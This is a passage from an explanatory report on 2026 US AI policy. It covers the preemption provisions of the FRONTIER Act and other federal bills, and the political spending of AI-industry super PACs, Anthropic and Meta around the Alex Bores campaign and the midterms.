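The other part is the phrase "specifically regulating", which appears in no existing federal preemption law. Bullock places it between two phrases that courts know. "Relating to" displaces any state law with a connection to the federal subject. "Expressly regulates", which Congress used in its 2003 law on spam email, displaces only state laws that name the subject in their text. Bullock expects judges applying the new phrase to look at what a state law does in practice. Otherwise a state could escape preemption by rewording its rules. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court found that federal law preempted a California ban on certain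 meat sales because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which Congress had barred states from regulating.

Suppose a state forbids chatbot operators from letting their chatbots encourage children to keep secrets from their parents. The law doesn't mention developers, but if the only reliable way to obey it is to retrain the underlying model, a developer could argue that the law in effect regulates development. The draft's exemption for rules on "post-deployment activities" might cover this law, and Bullock thinks such cases could go either way.

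He was more certain about several laws that have little to do with catastrophes. For example, the draft would almost certainly displace Texas's ban on developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material and the lighter law that replaced Colorado's rules on algorithmic discrimination. Trahan's office itself listed a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The draft offered no federal protection to replace these laws.

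Bullock worried even more that preemption would block laws states might pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He expects the risks to grow and become harder to deny, which would make stronger laws politically possible. States have also found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so preemption could leave the country with the rules of 2026 when it needs better ones.

The three-year limit partly addresses this concern, because states would get their powers back if Congress did nothing. But Congress could extend the limit, and three years is a long time in AI. For example, Mythos, the model that persuaded Trahan to support the bill, had been public knowledge for only two months when she released the draft.

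Bullock thought most of the draft's critics in AI safety would support it or stop opposing it if it used one-to-one preemption. Under this approach, Congress would take over audits, transparency and incident reporting, and leave Texas and Colorado's laws alone. Developers would still get one national rule on the subjects covered by the three frontier laws. A developer that mainly objects to duplicate frontier safety rules should therefore find the narrower clause nearly as good, and one that rejects it would have to explain which other state laws it wants to escape.

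### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors took much of this advice. On July 23 they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of the draft's main provisions on frontier safety. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the bill would preempt state laws only on the subjects it covers, which are transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could keep laws that protect minors and laws on how people use AI.

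The bill sorts developers into tiers, all of which start with a model trained on more than 10^26 computing operations:

| Developer | Revenue over the past 36 months | AI development spending over the same period | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and pass through a yearly compliance audit |
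| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also accept continuing assessment by a licensed verification organization |

The low revenue threshold for large developers closes a gap in the June draft and the state laws. Under those rules, a company that had raised billions of dollars to train models but sold almost nothing would have been exempt from the main duties.

The verification organizations would judge whether a developer's precautions are enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest assessors could easily disagree about how to apply this standard, which none of the three state laws contains. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives a very large developer 14 days after an assessment to explain how it will respond to the recommended corrections. The assessor then has a week to give a signed opinion on whether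 that response is adequate. Federal rules would determine when the developer must make the corrections.

Assessors would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, unless a victim could prove willful misconduct. Bullock had described lawsuits as nearly the only thing that would keep auditors honest in Illinois. The federal bill mostly removes that threat and relies on the government to revoke bad assessors' licenses.

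Most violations could cost a developer up to $1 million for each day they continued. A company just over the $5 billion threshold would average about $1.7 billion in revenue a year, and a year-long violation could cost it more than a fifth of that. California caps the fine for one violation at $1 million in total. Mowshowitz's complaint that fines are too small would still hold for the richest developers, but less strongly than it does under the state laws.

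The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model. A verification organization that concludes a released model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within three days. The Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. A longer suspension would require a full written finding, and a new one every 90 days. The developer could demand a fast hearing and then go to court.

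OpenAI's blueprint would not give CAISI this power. But the bill also offers developers protection that Anthropic lacked in June, when the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to the company's models. The summary describes these orders as the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

*What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, quotes Bullock calling the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he wanted some changes and thought passing it would be hard. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had been wary of the preemption in OpenAI's blueprint, called the bill meaningfully better than the June draft. ARI took a similar view in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

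The timing of preemption remained a problem. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, large developers would have until March 1, 2028, to publish their federal safety frameworks. If preemption began on signing, neither state nor federal law might require a framework for that year. It is also unclear whether existing state duties would survive, because the summary describes a ban on "new" state obligations but lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws the clause is aimed at.

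### Other federal bills

Congress has considered many other AI bills since 2025, but few would regulate frontier safety. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) includes bills on sexual deepfakes, election advertising and Medicare payments for AI health services. Bullock found most federal proposals inoffensive and said a typical one would convene a process to consider developing another process.

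He named two exceptions. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the 2023 hearing where Altman testified, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they take part. This is the closest proposal in Congress to what Altman described to Blumenthal, although it would make participation compulsory and leave open whether a model must eventually pass.

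The other exception is Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect employees who tell the government about a serious danger, whether or not anyone has broken the law.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, who helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, proposed a much broader bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It would displace state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but also impose a duty of care on developers. National Law Review noted that the bill contains many rules despite its deregulatory purpose. It also asked who would carry out the audits the bill requires, and whether a later administration could use enforcement as a political weapon.

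| Bill | Binding duties on frontier developers | State laws | Status | Endorsed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Microsoft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | No retaliation against employees who report dangers | No preemption of state AI safety laws | Introduced in 2025, not enacted | None known |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Federal testing as a condition of deployment | No preemption | Introduced in 2025, not enacted | None known |
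| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | A duty of care, among others | Preempts laws on catastrophic risk | Not enacted | None known |
| Great American AI Act | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports | Preempts laws on AI development for three years | Discussion draft, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act | None known |
| FRONTIER Act | Similar, with continuing assessment and emergency orders | Preempts laws on the same subjects | In House committees when last recorded in September 2026 | None known |

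### Do developers want the duties, the preemption or both?

The last column of the table is weak evidence, because a company can support a bill in private meetings, and one that stays silent doesn't necessarily oppose it. Still, a public endorsement is easy to give, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors were looking for them. Within a week of the bill's introduction, Trahan's office published praise from about ten researchers and organizations, but none from the five companies. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, added its support later, according to Capitol Releases.

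The trade association TechNet called the June draft "a constructive starting point" and welcomed the "continued evolution of the conversation" with the FRONTIER Act, but it did not endorse the bill or name anything it wanted changed. In 2025 TechNet had asked for a moratorium on state frontier laws until there were national standards, which the bill would set.

OpenAI says Congress should both impose binding duties and preempt state laws. This goes further than its 2025 position, when it was willing to accept preemption with voluntary cooperation. It has also accepted state duties in Illinois without preemption. But it has not publicly backed a federal bill that would bind it and leave state frontier laws in place, so it's hard to tell whether it would support federal duties without getting preemption in return.

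The FRONTIER Act is otherwise close to the blueprint, with safety frameworks, yearly audits, incident reports and a single national standard for all of them. OpenAI could reasonably object to the emergency orders, which would let the government halt a release, or to preemption narrower than it had proposed. If those are its objections, stating them would help its case, because critics could then judge them. In September, when the bill was already two months old, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules and urged Congress to act before adjourning.

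Anthropic has less reason to object to the emergency orders, because it proposed in June that the government be able to block unsafe models. Its framework is at least as strong a commitment to binding federal rules as OpenAI's, but it doesn't endorse a bill. Google last made a detailed request in 2025, when it asked for preemption with voluntary evaluations, which none of the bills in the table offers. Meta and Microsoft have complained about state rules or proposed licenses, but neither has a known position on a federal frontier bill of 2025 or 2026.

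### Prospects in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committees over the summer, but none had come up for debate by the full House by mid-September.

In November the discussion moved toward a federal floor that states could exceed. CCIA, a tech trade association led by Matt Schruers, was still arguing for one rulebook, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The outlet noted that the industry had already lost preemption fights in the Senate and in Connecticut.

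A federal floor would be awkward for developers who have said they want federal rules. It would set national standards, and some states might decide they needn't write their own, but companies would still have to obey California's laws. Developers who wanted federal law because Washington has more expertise could support a floor, but those who wanted to end the patchwork of state laws would have much less reason to. OpenAI has made both arguments since Kwon's letter.

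A new Congress begins in January. Any of these bills that has not passed by then will lapse, as the three that OpenAI endorsed in 2024 did, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

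## What did the industry's political money support?

In September 2026, Lehane asked Congress for mandatory safety rules. A year earlier, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that wanted light national regulation of AI to override state laws. Donations by a company's leaders may be better evidence of what they want than its letters or blog posts, which cost almost nothing. But much of the money came from individuals, who don't necessarily speak for their companies.

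### Who paid for Leading the Future

Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is a super PAC, a kind of American political committee that can accept unlimited donations from people, companies and unions. A super PAC can buy advertisements for or against candidates, but it can't give candidates money or plan its advertising with them. It must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission. Leading the Future has an affiliated super PAC for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, runs advertisements about policy and doesn't have to name its donors.

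The main committee had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and the Brockmans gave $12.5 million each. These four people supplied more than 99 percent of the money.

The network claimed to have raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), and more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The main committee's filing for 2025 showed $50.3 million, NOTUS reported. Gifts to the nonprofit and promises of future donations may account for the difference. The group had said the Brockmans would give another $25 million in 2026, but they didn't.

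The network's super PACs spent $37.3 million supporting or opposing candidates in 50 races, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a project that tracks technology companies' political money. About $18.8 million of this supported Republicans and $10.3 million supported Democrats. The filings may not show where all the money went. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), The Intercept found that the group had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

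### What national framework did it want?

In its launch statement, published in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the group promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, and the politicians who support those policies. The statement listed no safety duties for developers. That autumn, Build American AI prepared a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rather than state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

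In July 2026, Josh Vlasto, co-leader of Leading the Future, told CNBC that the group wanted a "broad, national, consistent framework". He denied that it was against state laws and pointed out that it supported New York's RAISE Act. That law puts binding duties on developers, so the group didn't oppose every safety rule. But accepting a state law that the governor has already signed is different from asking Congress for a federal one. Vlasto's description is about how widely the rules should apply, and it would fit a strict law or a very weak one. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint was far more specific about what developers should have to do.

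### The campaign against Alex Bores

The network's most expensive campaign was against Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and a sponsor of the RAISE Act. He ran for Congress in Manhattan's 12th District, where the main contest was the Democratic primary in June 2026. Think Big spent $8.2 million against him. According to Citation Needed's figures, this was essentially all the money the network spent opposing anyone.

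CNBC reported that Leading the Future opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stronger RAISE Act than the one Governor Hochul eventually accepted. She had persuaded legislators to weaken the reporting requirements and reduce the penalties. The group could therefore consistently support the final law and oppose Bores.

Its advertisements attacked Bores's trustworthiness, according to News Times (2026). They brought up a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud, which had spent $100,000 to help Bores in 2022. One asked whether Bores should be "shaping AI safety for our kids". A viewer could easily have concluded that the sponsors wanted stricter AI rules than Bores did.

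*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that a rival network, Public First, spent about $15 million supporting Bores. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) counts $21.3 million from the two networks together, which would make Public First's share slightly smaller. By either count, the networks spent more supporting Bores than opposing him. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so it's hard to read the result as a vote against regulation.

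The money may also have been meant to send a message to other candidates thinking of taking a side on AI regulation. Molly White, the writer who runs Citation Needed, called this a major aim of these super PACs in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). She thought a single new member of Congress would have little effect on AI law.

The campaign against Bores fits poorly with the federal-rules reply because he was trying to move from the state legislature to Congress. A group that objects only to states writing the rules has little reason to keep a state legislator out of Congress. It does have a reason if it expects him to push for strict federal rules or resist preemption. The spending against Bores was therefore at least partly about how strong the rules should be, not just which level of government should make them.

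### Does Brockman's money show OpenAI's position?

OpenAI moved toward supporting the RAISE Act while Leading the Future campaigned against the law's sponsor, Bores. Lehane praised the law in February 2026, when the group's ads against Bores were already running, and OpenAI formally supported it in June, the month of the primary. In April, Nathan Calvin of Encode had told Fortune he hoped for more constructive engagement "instead of attacking politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing" (Goldman, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*).

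OpenAI says the attacks weren't its own. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, which it posted on June 1, 2026, says the company had never donated to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign. It also says that the Brockmans supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI did not direct the group or have any view into its operations. Lehane had told staff in February that the company would not be donating to such groups anytime soon. He told CNN this was because it wanted to keep control of its political spending (Gold, *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*).

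The separation may not have been so complete. Brockman is a co-founder and one of the company's most senior executives, and friendlier regulation could make his stake in it more valuable. Goldman also wrote that Lehane was considered a force behind the super PAC's efforts, which would be a closer tie than a colleague's private donation. Some trackers count the Brockmans' $25 million under the company's name.

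Many OpenAI employees objected to the donation. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that some saw it as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. Brockman said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions. Ten days after OpenAI's post, he told staff in an internal message that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the group had become and had no plans to give more. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes his change of position to pressure from staff. In July, a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

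Personal donations from OpenAI's president and other staff supported opposing positions that summer, so they don't establish the company's own position. The president's $25 million is better evidence of the leadership's views than the $200,000 from other staff, but none of these donations was a corporate decision.

The Brockmans gave to Leading the Future on September 12, 2025, a month after OpenAI asked Newsom to let its federal agreement count as compliance with state law. The gift fits OpenAI's stated position at the time, which was preemption with voluntary federal cooperation, close to what Leading the Future wanted. By mid-2026 OpenAI was endorsing state laws and proposing compulsory federal testing. The gift is weak evidence that those later positions were insincere, especially since Brockman stopped giving.

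In *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, Stan (2026) argues that OpenAI's positions only appear to conflict, because its real interest is in who writes the rules. This would explain how OpenAI could ask for both state and federal laws in the same month. But most companies want to influence the laws that govern them, so this interest doesn't show how strict a law OpenAI would accept.

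### Anthropic and Meta

In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift of company money to Public First Action, the nonprofit associated with the Public First super PACs. Anthropic said the group opposed federal efforts to freeze state progress "without adequate federal safeguards", according to KERA News (2026). The group also wanted transparency from the companies building the most powerful models, limits on adversaries' access to AI technology, and protection for children.

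Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its $20 million gift on elections. The gift can't fund advertisements for candidates, but because it pays for public education, the group can spend more of its other money on politics. Sledge found that Amodei separately gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First network.

Brad Carson, who heads the nonprofit, also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation. He told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach. That is close to Amodei's 2025 position, so Anthropic's spending matches its stated policy quite well. But Anthropic also has commercial interests, since rules based on what it already does would cost it less than they would cost some competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to get regulation that favored it. Public First Action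 keeps its other donors secret, as Build American AI does.

Meta concentrated on the states. In August 2025 it announced a super PAC for California elections, and the next month it started a national one, the American Technology Excellence Project, for state races elsewhere. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state politics that year. Meta said it wanted to elect candidates of either party who supported AI development and American technology companies. It had also warned that California's regulation could stifle innovation.

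| Recipient | Main known money | Who gave it | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $75 million | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans, personally | One national framework for AI |
| Public First Action | $20 million | Anthropic | Safeguards, and no freeze on state laws without them |
| Public First network | $1 million | Amodei, personally | Electing candidates who favor stronger safeguards |
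| Meta's super PACs | $65 million planned | Meta | Electing state candidates who support AI development |

Meta can't attribute this spending to an executive's private views. The spending also fits poorly with a simple preference for federal rules, because state legislators can't pass a federal law, though they can pass fewer or milder state laws. Meta could reasonably answer that until Congress acts, it has to deal with the states and would want to avoid a patchwork of state laws.

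### Lobbying reports and the Encode subpoena

Companies also pay lobbyists to talk to officials directly. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Anthropic reported $720,000 and Meta about $24 million. Meta's total covers advertising, children's safety and many other subjects besides AI, so it can't be used to compare Meta's lobbying on frontier safety with OpenAI's.

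Companies file federal lobbying reports every quarter, listing the subjects and bills their lobbyists worked on and the agencies or houses of Congress they contacted. California requires similar reports that list total payments and the bills involved. Companies don't have to say in either report whether they supported a bill, opposed it or wanted one clause changed, and neither report breaks down the total by bill.

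Suppose two developers each spend $100,000 on lobbying in Sacramento in the same quarter, and both list SB 53. Their reports could look identical even if one spent nearly all of the money trying to pass the bill and the other spent it trying to weaken it. To find out which side a company was on, readers need its letters, the lists of supporters and opponents in legislative committee analyses, or accounts from people involved.

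The most bitter dispute over OpenAI's conduct during the SB 53 debate concerned a lawsuit, which lobbying reports don't cover. In August 2025, while the legislature was considering the bill, a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding documents. Calvin made this public in October, saying OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using its legal fight with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics who supported SB 53, and denied that Musk was involved with Encode.

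Kwon replied that Encode had involved itself in the case by filing a brief supporting Musk, who was suing to stop OpenAI's restructuring. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode and whether Encode was working with Musk, and that subpoenas were a normal part of litigation. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only suggested ways to harmonize it with other standards.

Encode's brief gave OpenAI a legitimate reason to ask about links to Musk. It is harder to justify a demand for messages with legislators on that basis, though lawyers often begin with broad requests. SB 53 passed despite the subpoena. But whatever OpenAI intended, a small organization may well hesitate to support a bill if doing so could bring it an expensive legal demand.

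### What happened in November 2026

AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats during the election cycle, according to White's tracker. By early July, 25 of Leading the Future's first 28 candidates had won their primaries and two had yet to compete, though many of these candidates were likely to win anyway.

The group was cautious in the general election. Sledge found that by late October, only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts thought the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent.

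The network spent about $5 million, its most on any competitive race, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races also lost, including some backed by Public First. Public First nevertheless called the results a crushing blow to the industry's efforts against regulation, Stan reported. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

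These losses don't prove that the money had no effect or that voters rejected preemption. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and a Republican candidate might have lost with any amount of AI money. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that opposition to data centers also helped shape several races, and a voter angry about electricity bills may have no opinion on who should regulate frontier models. A super PAC can also influence legislators who fear it will spend against them, even if it wins few close races. But *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argues that the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs, which Leading the Future had copied, lost much of that power in November.

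The election also changed who will decide on preemption. In July, Scalise told CNBC that overriding state AI laws would be "the foundation of anything we do", but his party will be in the minority from January. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, also told CNBC that members of both parties disapproved of "preempting with nothing".
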